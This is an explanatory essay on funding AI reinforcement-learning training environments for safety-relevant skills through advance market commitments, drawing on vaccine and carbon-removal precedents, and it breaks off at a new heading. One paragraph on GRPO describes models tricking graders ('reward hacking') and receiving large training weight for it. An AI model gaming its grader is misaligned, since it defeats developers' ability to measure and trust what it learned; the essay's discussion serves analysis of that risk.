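# Advance market commitments for AI training environments that teach safety-relevant skills

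## What reward environments are and how an advance market commitment pays for a product

An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product is ready, to pay a set amount for each qualifying unit delivered. Economists devised it for vaccines that firms had little commercial reason to develop, and buyers of carbon removal later adapted it. A philanthropic or public sponsor could in principle use the same kind of promise to fund software in which AI models practise skills that make AI safer. The sponsor would put up the money and release it only when a company that trains frontier AI models had demonstrably used the software in training. No funded commitment of this kind appears to exist as of December 2026.

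A reward environment, also called a reinforcement learning (RL) environment, is software in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores that guide its training. A builder, which may be a firm, a nonprofit or a research group, makes the environment, and a developer trains a model on it. Safety-relevant skills are those that help people make AI safer or withstand its risks, such as patching software or finding errors in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

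### How a model learns from an environment

A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is the program, model or rubric used to score an attempt. Barber and Denain, who had surveyed the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI by early 2026, give the example of a code repository with a bug. The instruction is to fix the bug, the environment supplies the operating system and tools, and the grader runs the repository's tests. In another of their examples, the environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model has to build a pivot table, and the grader compares it with a reference solution. One spreadsheet copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one.

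Training on a task follows a short loop:

1. The model receives the instruction and makes several complete attempts, each of which is a rollout.
2. The grader scores every rollout.
3. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the conduct in the better rollouts becomes more likely and the conduct in the worse ones less likely.
4. The loop moves on to another task.

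The third step needs a measure of "better". Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes it from the other rollouts of the same task. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, credits the method to the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024 and gives the formula:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the score of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the scores of all rollouts in the group. A is the rollout's advantage, which sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards or away from that rollout.

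Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 of them pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. With pass-or-fail scores, the advantage of a success reduces to √(failures/successes). *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses this result to point out a weakness. A lone success among 8 attempts would get an advantage of √7, or 2.65, even if the model had reached it by luck. It would get the same large weight if the model had tricked the grader, which helps explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees put resistance to such tricks ("reward hacking") at the top of their quality criteria.

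When all 8 attempts pass or all 8 fail, every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, which leaves the formula undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, so the task gives no learning signal. Learning therefore concentrates on tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives formally. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes two newer variants that soften this rule a little. One detects groups with identical scores and resamples, and the other extracts some signal from such groups by using the model's uncertainty over individual words, but neither makes a task that the model always passes a good training task.

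So the value of a task depends on which model trains on it, which matters to anyone promising to pay for tasks in advance. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 8 rollouts has a 15% chance of including a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance, so hard tasks need more rollouts and more computing. One person said a developer might discard a task with a pass rate of about 70% and move on to harder ones. The same task can be too hard for this year's model, useful for the next one, and too easy to be useful for the one after that.

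### Who builds environments and what they cost

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and at large and small AI companies. The interviewees are anonymous and many have something to sell, so the prices they gave are best treated as informal industry knowledge, though several agreed on the main figures.

Specialised startups build many of the environments. Data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mostly human-labelled examples, now also sell environments. Software companies are well placed to help simulate their own products. AI developers also build environments themselves, partly to avoid paying vendors' margins and partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 environment startups in January 2026. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and one to three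 main customers.

Prices vary with the complexity of the work and the expertise that goes into it. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (late 2026). At that rate, five hours of a lawyer's time costs $2,000, as much as most finished tasks sell for. In China, 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (late 2026) gave prices for records of what users do inside an application. These records are raw training material without a grader, so their prices are only loosely comparable to those of tasks.

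| Item | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, usual range | $200 to $2,000 | by early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| One unusually complex software task | $20,000, rare | by early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | January 2026 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 | by early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| Supply contract | often six to seven figures a quarter | by early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
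| Record of a user's actions, China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) | November 2026 | 硅星人 |
| Record of a full work process, China | about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | November 2026 | 硅星人 |

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly 4 to 5 times as much as a non-exclusive one. A builder therefore needs four or five non-exclusive customers to earn as much as from one exclusive sale, and there are not many more large customers than that. A sponsor who wants several developers to train on the same environment is asking the builder to give up the premium for exclusivity, and will probably have to compensate the builder for it.

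A developer pays for the computing used to train on a task as well as for the task itself. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, published in August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu forecast this computing cost for about a year ahead. They assumed 64 rollouts per task, 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per rollout, and a price of $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 for one training run. Using the task five times over its lifetime brings the total to $2,400. With the 100,000-token rollouts that they saw at the time, the lifetime total is about $480, close to the $500 that they thought a developer should then spend on procuring each task. They argue that a developer wastes expensive computing by running cheap, uninformative tasks, so spending on tasks and computing should rise together.

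The $2,400 figure may be too high. The $15 was a retail price that includes the seller's margin, and many tasks need far fewer tokens. The estimate also comes from Mechanize, a company that builds environments and gains when developers pay more for them. But even if the true figure is much lower, a free environment still costs the developer money to use, so a sponsor cannot assume that giving one away will get it into a training run.

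Estimates of total spending are further apart. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the venture capital firm Wing VC put Anthropic's annual spending with coding and computer-use vendors in the tens of millions of dollars, on contracts from 2025, and expected developers' spending to grow three to five times into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave that spending below $1 billion. The first figure is a budget under discussion and the second is an investor's guess about a subset of vendors, so neither is reliable enough to set the size of a fund.

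Later company results are more solid and show a large market with few buyers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from foundation model developers, and paid about two thirds of its revenue to its expert contractors. That revenue covers expert feedback and evaluation as well as environments. Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds environments for financial work, said that its annualised revenue had passed the mid-eight figures and that four of the top five closed-source US developers were customers (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

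Buyers have also become more selective. 硅星人 reported that by November 2026, model companies in China were calculating the return on their data purchases and running ablations, which compare training with and without a given ingredient. Some blacklisted suppliers after finding disorder in the data. Builders are now less able to count on selling a mediocre product than they once were, so they would find it harder to collect from a commitment that paid for a developer's acceptance alone.

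### Which skills the market pays for

Kourabi and Patel found that coding environments were the most sought after in January 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected environments for office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, to grow fastest. One founder explained that developers look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Coding and office work meet both criteria because companies pay for software and office labour, and developers can grade much of the output cheaply with a test suite or a reference spreadsheet. Investors have followed this demand, and in October 2026 a startup called Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs for AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn*).

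Public tests of AI have a similar tilt. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to American occupations and found that they covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 33 of 48 in business and finance, but only 15 of 60 in science and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. This fits the interviews, though it is a vendor's own count and covers tests rather than training environments, which are mostly private.

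BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has called for evaluations and environments in safety research, cyber defence, pandemic preparedness and information integrity. The market will probably supply too few of them, for two reasons. First, a company that pays for the training can charge for only part of the benefit. If its model becomes good at finding flaws in alignment research, rival developers and the public gain too. Second, the work is hard to grade. Test suites can't determine whether a criticism of a research paper is correct and important, and graders that rely on expert judgement cost more and are easier to fool.

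It is reasonable to presume under-supply for the skills that are hardest to grade and sell, but a sponsor would need evidence of it for other skills. Patching software is a form of coding, the best-funded domain, and ordinary commercial demand may produce much of the relevant training. Developers also have their own reasons to work on safety research. Anthropic published experiments in 2026 in which AI agents devised methods for reducing alignment failures in other models, and the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Developers tend to build environments in house where they have the expertise, as they do in AI research, so environments for safety research may exist that no outsider has seen.

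### How an advance market commitment pays

A sponsor who wants more of these environments could give a builder a grant. This is push funding, which pays for work in advance. The sponsor has to choose a builder while knowing less than the builder does about whether the project will succeed, and loses the money if it fails. Pull funding pays for a result after it is delivered, so the builder bears the risk of failure. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the first vaccine commitment, present pull funding in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) as a supplement to push funding, not a replacement. Using both suits this market, because a startup with a dozen employees may be unable to wait a year or two for its first payment.

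Prizes are a simple kind of pull funding. A prize pays for meeting a stated standard or for beating the other entries, whether or not anybody uses the winning work. The *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, for instance, invited people to submit example tasks for a model, each with 2 to 20 pairs of inputs and ideal outputs, and preferred tasks that would help alignment research more than AI research in general. Such a contest can produce good tasks that no developer trains on. In an ordinary purchase, the buyer pays for what suits its own needs, so the product is likely to be used. But nobody pays for the benefit to everyone else, and the builder usually has no assurance of a sale when deciding whether to start.

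In an advance market commitment, a sponsor subsidizes purchases that ordinary buyers decide to make. Levine, in an essay also titled *Advance Market Commitments*, lists guaranteed funding, a product specification, a trusted judge of whether products meet it, and set prices at the start and end of the purchasing period. Kremer and colleagues describe the opening price as a top-up that the sponsor adds to what the ordinary buyer pays. In return, the seller accepts a price cap that still applies after the fund runs out.

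In a hypothetical example, a sponsor sets aside $3 million in a legally binding agreement and publishes a specification for tasks that teach models to find errors in alignment research. Any builder may enter. For each of the first 2,000 qualifying tasks that a developer trains on, the builder receives $2,000, made up of $500 from the developer and a $1,500 top-up from the sponsor. Once the fund is empty, the builder must keep offering the tasks for no more than $500 each. If no builder produces qualifying tasks, or no developer trains on them, the sponsor keeps its $3 million.

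The promise has to come before the builder invests because of what economists call the hold-up problem. If a builder spends $1 million on an environment that only a handful of developers could use, that money is already gone when bargaining starts. A developer can then offer $600,000, knowing that the builder is better off accepting than walking away. A builder who foresees this won't make the environment. Kremer and colleagues show that the problem leads vaccine makers to invest too little or not at all, and that a subsidy fixed before they invest helps. Environment builders seem at least as exposed, because they have few potential buyers and other customers would have little use for software made to train frontier models.

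The developer's $500 also serves as a market test. Kremer and colleagues value the buyer's own payment for products that are still far from completion, because it stops the sponsor from paying for things that meet a specification but that nobody wants. A developer that spends its own money and computing power on a task gives some evidence that the task is worth training on.

Other parts of the vaccine design carry over less well. A low price after the fund runs out is worth a lot for a vaccine, because a vaccine that works today will mostly work in ten years. Training tasks become outdated faster. Halluminate's chief executive told Shao that the complexity of its environments has to double roughly every six to eight months to keep pushing frontier models. The underlying software lasts longer, and Kourabi and Patel note that developers reuse copied websites for later models, so a price cap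 might be more useful if it covered new tasks in an existing environment. Capacity is also a different problem. Kremer and colleagues warn that a plain subsidy per dose lets a sole supplier collect the entire fund while building only a small factory. Another copy of an environment costs almost nothing to make, but a steady supply of fresh tasks at the right difficulty is scarce, so a sponsor would have to tie its money to that supply.

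No established body decides whether a reward environment qualifies, either. Drug regulators can do this for vaccines, but Levine notes that funders would have to create their own process for other kinds of product.

A designer therefore has three questions to answer:

- **What counts as delivery?** Delivery is the event that releases the sponsor's money. A vaccine dose is easy to count, but a developer could buy an environment and never use it, or run a handful of rollouts to satisfy the contract. Barber and Denain found that even the builders do not always know how their customers use what they buy.
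- **What should the sponsor pay?** The top-up has to reach the reservation price of the builder and of the developer, the lowest payment at which each will take part. Both have reason to overstate it.
- **What would have happened anyway?** Additionality is the share of the paid-for training that would not have taken place without the payment. If a developer was going to train on the same tasks regardless, the sponsor's $3 million raises the builder's income and leaves the model as it would have been.

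## What the vaccine and carbon-removal commitments bought

The sponsors of a childhood vaccine and the buyers of carbon removal have already had to decide what counts as delivery, who checks it and what happens when it is late. The vaccine commitment paid for a product that was almost ready, and within seven years of the launch its suppliers were providing more than 160 million doses a year. The carbon-removal commitment pays for technologies still unproven at commercial scale, and by October 2026 its suppliers had delivered about 5% of the contracted tons.

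### The pneumococcal contract

Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries, according to a 2007 estimate by the World Health Organization (WHO). A vaccine for infants had been on sale in the United States since 2000, but it didn't cover several of the strains that matter most in Africa and South-East Asia. That history comes from Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation for Gavi, the alliance that finances vaccines for lower-income countries. The drug companies GSK and Pfizer were already developing broader vaccines, but nobody knew whether they would build enough factory capacity to supply countries that could pay very little.

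In 2007 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to change that. Gavi's *How it works* lists individual pledges of between $50 million and $635 million. The commitment launched in June 2009, when the parties signed the legal agreements. Manufacturers had told the designers that the US government had once failed to buy the seasonal flu vaccine it had said it wanted, so the World Bank put the pledges on its own balance sheet. A company deciding whether to build a factory then had to trust the World Bank rather than six sponsors.

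Under Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), a manufacturer promised at least 10 million doses a year for at least ten years, and could take up to five years to build the capacity first. Its first doses earned $7 each. Gavi and the recipient countries paid the ordinary price, which was capped at $3.50, and the fund paid the rest. Once a manufacturer had used up its share of the fund, it had to keep supplying doses at the ordinary price. The cap could rise only after a review, which a manufacturer could request because of inflation or a change in law or regulation that had materially affected its production costs. MSF Access Campaign (2020) argued that a lower cap might have been enough.

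Gavi expected demand to peak at 200 million doses a year, and a manufacturer's share of the fund depended on how much of that it promised to supply:

share of the fund = promised doses per year / 200 million

A manufacturer that promised 30 million doses a year earned 30/200, or 15%, of the $1.5 billion, which is $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that money covers the top-up on about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million that the manufacturer would supply over ten years. If the ordinary price stayed at $3.50 throughout, the manufacturer would receive $1.05 billion in ordinary payments and $225 million from the top-up, an average of $4.25 a dose. The 21% is the same for a contract of any size, and a manufacturer could get a larger share of the fund only by promising more capacity.

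The contracts fixed the price much more firmly than the quantity. Firm orders covered only 20%, 15% and 10% of supply in the first three years of each agreement, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019. Dalberg calculated that the guarantee covered 6% of the contracts' value. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, was the buyer and could decline the rest. GSK and Pfizer both told Dalberg that a guarantee this small was largely irrelevant to their decisions, although they thought larger ones could reduce risk and cost.

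Checking a dose was comparatively easy because most of the institutions needed already existed. WHO reviewed each vaccine's quality through its prequalification process. A new Independent Assessment Committee compared the vaccine with a published target profile, covering such things as strains and packaging, and its decisions were final. UNICEF ordered the doses, and the World Bank released the top-up when Gavi asked for it. The committee had little to do, and at the time of Dalberg's evaluation it had not met since August 2010.

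However, the target profile missed a handling problem that caused delays. GSK's vaccine met the specification, but it originally came in a two-dose vial without preservative, and health workers had little established practice for handling such vials once opened.

The deed also let Gavi and the World Bank, acting together, suspend payments if a vaccine lost its licence or WHO approval, or if the manufacturer became insolvent or materially breached the terms. They then had up to 60 working days to look for a remedy before deciding whether to cancel. Another manufacturer could take over the doses from a terminated contract. If the offer closed at the end of 2020 with money left over, the sponsors would meet to discuss how to use it.

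### What the vaccine money bought

UNICEF issued its first call for offers in September 2009 and received four. In March 2010 it signed with GSK and Pfizer, the only companies whose vaccines WHO had accepted for review. The agreements were provisional until the committee ruled each vaccine eligible, in April and August. Three more rounds followed, and Gavi's figures show that the formula applied in each.

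| Year signed | Promised doses a year | Share of fund | Top-up | Ordinary price at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GSK 30 million, Pfizer 30 million | 30% | $450 million | $3.50 |
| 2011 | GSK 18 million, Pfizer 18 million | 18% | $270 million | $3.50 |
| 2013 | GSK 24 million, Pfizer 26 million | 25% | $375 million | $3.40 |
| 2018 | Pfizer 19 million | 9.5% | $142.5 million | $2.95 |
| Total | 165 million | 82.5% | $1,237.5 million | |

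UNICEF's orders of pneumococcal vaccine rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 58 million in 2012 and 164 million in 2016, and were 161 million in 2019. By 2019, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. Nicaragua was the first to introduce one that met the target profile, in December 2010, four months after WHO approved it. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC* puts the normal lag between rich and poor countries at 10 to 15 years for vaccines this complex. Comparing that lag with Nicaragua's four months slightly overstates the improvement, because the older vaccine had been on the US market for ten years by 2010.

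Supply and demand often did not match in the early years. UNICEF contracted for 6 million doses from Pfizer in 2010, but Pfizer produced only 4.3 million. In 2012 GSK had 12 million more doses than countries were ready to take, while Pfizer could not make enough. Bolivia and Senegal preferred Pfizer's vaccine and waited for it. UNICEF bought GSK's surplus for delivery the following year, partly to keep GSK expanding. It also amended the contracts every year, moving doses between years without changing each contract's total, so manufacturers still owed any late doses and UNICEF could still buy them.

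Vaccine shortages caused only some of the delays. Dalberg reports that 14 countries had to postpone introductions planned for 2012 and 2013. Nine did so only because they were not ready, for example because they lacked cold storage or trained staff. Three had a mixture of causes, and two were waiting for vaccine.

The dose was a limited unit of measurement. UNICEF could count the doses it ordered and shipped, but the top-up did not depend on whether a clinic gave them to anyone. The main safeguard was an entry rule that required a country to have 70% coverage with the basic diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine before joining. To learn how many children had received the pneumococcal vaccine, Gavi relied on separate estimates by WHO and UNICEF, which put coverage across the 73 countries at 48% in 2018. Those estimates could change, and orders fell in 2018 mainly because a new survey in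 Nigeria had found lower coverage than officials had assumed.

The manufacturers also received the top-up early. By the end of 2019 the fund had paid out nearly all of the $1.24 billion allocated to GSK and Pfizer, although more than a third of the contracted doses were still to be delivered at the ordinary price. The buyer paying that price was mostly Gavi, which is also funded by aid. By then it had spent a further $2.99 billion on the vaccine from its general budget, more than twice what the commitment had paid.

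UNICEF held back part of the fund to attract more manufacturers and lower the price. Dalberg's 2013 analysis assumed that a third manufacturer would enter in 2017, but the Serum Institute of India did not receive WHO approval until 19 December 2019. It then agreed to supply 10 million doses a year for ten years at $2 each, according to the Gavi and UNICEF announcement in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020).

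Two days after the Serum Institute signed, the sponsors withdrew the remaining money and moved it to a fund for COVID-19 vaccines (Usher, 2020, *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*). The transfer was about $177.5 million (Health Policy Watch, *US$ 8.8 billion pledged for Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*). The offer had been due to stay open for another six months, so a fourth manufacturer close to approval would have had no money left to compete for. The lower price has also spread slowly. Stop Pneumonia's *SECURE PCV* (2026) counted only nine low- and middle-income countries using the cheapest pneumococcal vaccine.

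The pilot ended in 2020, but its contracts run until 2029. Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026) reported that 73 million children were immunised in 2025, a figure that covers every vaccine Gavi supports. For the pneumococcal vaccine alone, Stop Pneumonia's *Historic Milestone* reported in July 2026 that 71% of the world's children were protected, and 70% of infants in Africa. China, Egypt and 21 other low- and middle-income countries still did not offer the vaccine.

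It is harder to establish how much of this the commitment caused. According to Gavi's summary of the final evaluation, the evaluators credited the commitment with expanding supply and speeding up uptake, but noted that demand might have been high without it. They found no evidence that it accelerated research on new vaccines, but did find that it encouraged multi-dose vials, which helped to increase supply and cut the cost of each dose. They also said that over-optimistic demand forecasts had eroded manufacturers' confidence.

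Pfizer said that the commitment had spurred it to invest more than $100 million in capacity, but GSK's account suggests that it began planning its large Singapore plant before discussions of the commitment started. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, concede that they have no valid counterfactual. They argue that the vaccine is so cost-effective that even a small chance that the commitment sped it up would justify the money. That is a reasonable defence of this purchase, but it depends on the vaccine's value and would not apply to a product whose benefits are uncertain.

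### How Frontier buys carbon removal

Frontier is a group of companies that jointly buy carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it. It launched in 2022 with a plan to spend $1 billion by 2030. Hardly anyone was buying permanent removal then, so the group set out to show entrepreneurs and investors that there would be customers.

Frontier's members pay the whole price of a ton, rather than topping up an ordinary buyer's payment as the vaccine commitment did, and they choose their suppliers. Frontier's *Apply* states that meeting the criteria does not guarantee a purchase, because staff also judge the team, the fit with other purchases and whether the money would make a difference. A carbon-removal company learns its price only when it negotiates a contract, whereas a vaccine manufacturer could read the price and the formula for its share before it applied,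 although UNICEF still decided how much to order.

Frontier buys in two main ways:

- Prepurchases are worth about $250,000 to $1.5 million each. Frontier pays in advance, and the supplier should be able to deliver its first tons within one to two years. These are a form of push funding, and Frontier accepts that it may lose the money.
- Offtakes are worth about $10 million to $50 million each and make up most of the spending. They are legally binding contracts to buy tons at an agreed price "if and when delivered". The supplier must already have tested its technology at small pilot scale and be able to deliver at least 10,000 tons within five years.

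One of the larger offtakes shows how long buyers can wait for delivery. Frontier agreed to pay Arbor, a Californian startup, $41 million for 116,000 tons, or about $353 a ton, Latitude Media reported. Arbor turns waste wood into gas, burns it to generate electricity and stores the carbon dioxide underground. Its plant should open in 2028 and deliver the tons over two years. Before then, Arbor has to meet technical milestones in the contract, which should give Frontier some warning if the project is going wrong. Arbor also plans to sell electricity and water, so it does not depend on Frontier alone for revenue.

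A ton of carbon removal is harder to count than a dose of vaccine. In a closed system, such as a machine that captures carbon dioxide from the air, the operator can meter the gas on its way to storage. Open systems remove carbon dioxide in a field or the sea. In enhanced rock weathering, for example, crushed rock spread on farmland reacts with carbon dioxide, and the supplier has to estimate the amount removed from soil measurements. Frontier expects these estimates to rely more on models as the method grows.

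Frontier requires offtake suppliers to have a written protocol for measuring removal and to be in talks with an organisation that issues credits for it. The parties discount the number of tons on offer to allow for uncertainty. For example, if a supplier expects to remove 10,000 tons and the agreed discount is 20%, it can sell 8,000. The supplier has a reason to improve its measurements, because a smaller discount leaves it with more tons to sell.

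When Frontier launched in 2022, no third-party registry or protocol existed for permanent carbon removal, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). By June 2026, registries had made verified deliveries possible for all the major methods, including those that work in soil and seawater. A buyer can therefore commit before anyone can verify delivery, but Frontier had years before most of its tons were due and could learn from prepurchases in the meantime.

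Frontier's *Progress* dashboard gives the position in October 2026:

| Measure | Total | Added since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money contracted | $679 million | $101 million |
| Tons contracted | 1,835,427 | 243,300 |
| Tons delivered | 91,837 | 63,800 |

Suppliers had delivered 5% of the contracted tons, with more than two thirds of those deliveries coming in the past year. Many of the remaining tons are not due for years, and the dashboard does not show how many are late, so the 5% does not measure how often suppliers have failed to deliver. Frontier warns that some tons will be late and others may never arrive. Across the industry, suppliers had delivered about 2.5% of the tons they had sold when Latitude Media reported the Arbor deal.

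The average price is about $370 a ton, well above the $100 that Frontier wants suppliers to be able to reach at scale. Contracts added since November 2025 average about $415. The higher average may reflect a different mix of technologies rather than rising costs, but these prices give no sign yet that costs are falling.

If an offtake supplier fails, Frontier's members keep their money and lose mainly time. Hannah Bebbington, Frontier's head of deployment, told Latitude Media that the group had expected delays in 2025 and that some of its technologies would not work. The same terms burden the supplier, which has to finance a plant before it earns anything. A signed offtake can help it raise that money, and Frontier now wants its contracts to be large enough to get commercial plants built.

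In June 2026 Frontier added $915 million, bringing its total commitment to $1.8 billion. The buyers include Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and Anthropic. At least one frontier AI developer has therefore already joined an advance market commitment, but as a buyer it did not have to open its own training to inspection. Frontier plans to spend the new money on about 10 to 15 companies, through purchase agreements of 8 to 10 years that may run until 2040. It will favour places where governments seem likely to take over as customers.

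That last condition is the scheme's biggest uncertainty. Frontier reports that about a dozen companies were working on carbon removal in 2022 and hundreds are now, and that more than 350 other corporate buyers have bought almost four million tons. These figures are encouraging, but they come from Frontier itself, and climate policy was changing over the same period. Frontier acknowledges that it does not know whether demand will grow enough.

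### Close and distant targets

Kremer and colleagues separate products that are technologically close from those that are technologically distant. The pneumococcal vaccine was close because a version for rich countries was on the market and the versions for poor countries were in late-stage trials. A sponsor of such a product can read the trial results and write a specification with some confidence. Most of the money goes toward getting the manufacturer to build enough capacity, and the manufacturer's main information advantage over the sponsor is that it knows the cost of production.

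A malaria vaccine was a distant target when economists first proposed these commitments. Researchers knew much more than sponsors about whether their approach might work, and nobody could describe the finished product in detail. Distant products also need larger rewards, because a company has to pay for the research as well as the factory and may end up with nothing to sell. The original 2005 blueprint estimated that matching the revenue from a medicine for rich countries would take $3 billion per disease, twice the size of the pneumococcal fund.

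Kremer and colleagues think distant targets might bring larger overall benefits but expect politics to favour close ones. A company with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby for a commitment, and a politician may have left office before a commitment to a distant target produces results. They suggest launching several commitments together, some for quick results and some for ambitious ones.

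The vaccine commitment provides little evidence about whether a commitment can bring a distant product into existence. The finding that it did not accelerate research is weak evidence against this, because GSK and Pfizer had little research left to do. The Serum Institute's vaccine was further from completion, but it also received substantial push funding, and one of the company's executives told Dalberg that the commitment had not influenced its decision to start research in 2008. Frontier targets more distant products, so it pays for the earliest ones in advance.

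Some training environments would be close to existing products, and others would be further away. Builders already sell environments similar to one for patching software, but an environment for judging criticisms of alignment research is more distant because that work is so hard to grade.

The table below compares the two existing units with a hypothetical one, the use of an environment in training, shown in the last column as an illustration.

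| | Vaccine dose | Ton of carbon removal | Training use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One dose of an eligible vaccine | One ton removed and stored, after a discount for uncertainty | Unsettled: perhaps a task, a rollout or a training run |
| Ordinary buyer | Gavi and the recipient countries | Companies that volunteer, and perhaps governments later | The developer |
| Verifier | WHO and a committee for quality, UNICEF for quantity | Independent registries and credit issuers | None yet, and the evidence is in the developer's private records |
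| Time to delivery | Nine months from the first contract to the first country, and up to five years to build capacity | One to two years for prepurchases, often longer for offtakes | Probably months, since tasks soon become too easy |
| What could go wrong | Shortages, unprepared clinics, or doses that reach no child | Plants that open late or never work, or tons that suppliers measure wrongly | A token amount of training, or training that the developer had planned anyway |

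## Deciding whether a commitment fits, and whether to pay the builder or the developer

A sponsor first needs to know why nobody is already building the environment it wants and training on it. Builders may be able to make it but fear that no developer will buy it, or developers may gain too little from the skill to spend computing power on it. Nobody may know how to build the environment yet, in which case a promise to pay on delivery will do little by itself.

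### Why a rich buyer might not buy

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model a commitment for a country that can't pay for a vaccine, either because it is too poor or because its leaders have other priorities. Poverty explains much of the weak demand for the pneumococcal vaccine, but it can't explain weak demand among companies that discuss spending $1 billion a year on environments. A developer that passes over an environment that teaches a safety-relevant skill probably sees better uses for its money and chips.

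A developer may invest too little in safety training because it has to share the benefits with its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training and only then negotiates its fees. A safer model saves the agencies money by making fewer embarrassing mistakes, but the developer can't recover the whole saving through its fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The analysis covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. The shortfall is likely to be larger for skills that protect people who never buy the model, since the developer can't charge them anything.

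Computing power is scarce even for a company with plenty of cash. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines whether extra computing power for safety research should come from the share used to serve customers or the share used for capability research, which makes models more powerful. Either way, the developer gives up computing power it could have used for other work, even if the environment is free.

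### Three cases

Suppose a task uses $2,400 of computing over its lifetime and the builder charges a licence fee of $2,000, equal to what the task cost to make. A developer will train on it only if it expects at least $4,400 of value in return. The three valuations below are invented, because developers do not publish theirs. They could represent a developer capturing 50%, 35% or 15% of $10,000 in total benefits from training on the task.

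| Value to the developer | Highest licence fee it would pay | Decision at $2,000 | Smallest payment that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $2,600 | Trains | None needed |
| $3,500 | $1,100 | Declines | $900 to the builder, so that the fee can fall to $1,100 |
| $1,500 | None | Declines, and would decline a free task too | $900 to the developer, and $2,000 to the builder for making the task |

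At $5,000 the developer trains anyway, so a top-up would only increase somebody's profit. But a builder that has yet to make the task may worry that the developer will bargain the fee down once the money is spent. A guarantee could solve that problem more cheaply than a top-up. The sponsor would promise to buy the task for $2,000 if no developer did, and would pay nothing if the sale went ahead. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Market Shaping*, the Gates Foundation and other donors used similar guarantees of sales volumes to halve the prices of selected health products, with the foundation paying for any unmet demand. A guarantee for environments could leave the sponsor buying tasks that nobody trains on, so it should cover only part of the builder's output.

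The standard commitment works best at $3,500, where the licence fee keeps the developer from training. The developer declines at a fee of $2,000 but will train once a top-up to the builder cuts it to $1,100 or less.

At $1,500 the developer would lose $900 even on a free task, because the computing costs more than the training is worth to it. Topping up the builder's pay can't fix this, however large the top-up, because the developer would still lose money if the builder cut its fee to zero. Someone would have to pay the developer at least $900 and also cover the cost of making the task, for a total of $2,900.

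These results depend on the cost of computing. If the developer could earn $4,000 by using the same chips for something else, a developer that valued the task at $3,500 would refuse it even for free and would need to be paid $500 to use it. If the true cost of computing were only $1,000, a developer that valued the task at $1,500 would pay up to $500 for a licence.

A sponsor can find out roughly which case it faces before it commits much money. It could pay a builder to make perhaps 50 tasks and offer them free to several developers. If developers train on them, the licence fee was probably the obstacle. If they refuse, the sponsor should ask why, since they may think the tasks are poor or already have their own. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently brought substantially more of this work in house. The sponsor should treat the developers' answers with some scepticism,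 because a developer that expects a subsidy has a reason to appear uninterested.

### Whom to pay

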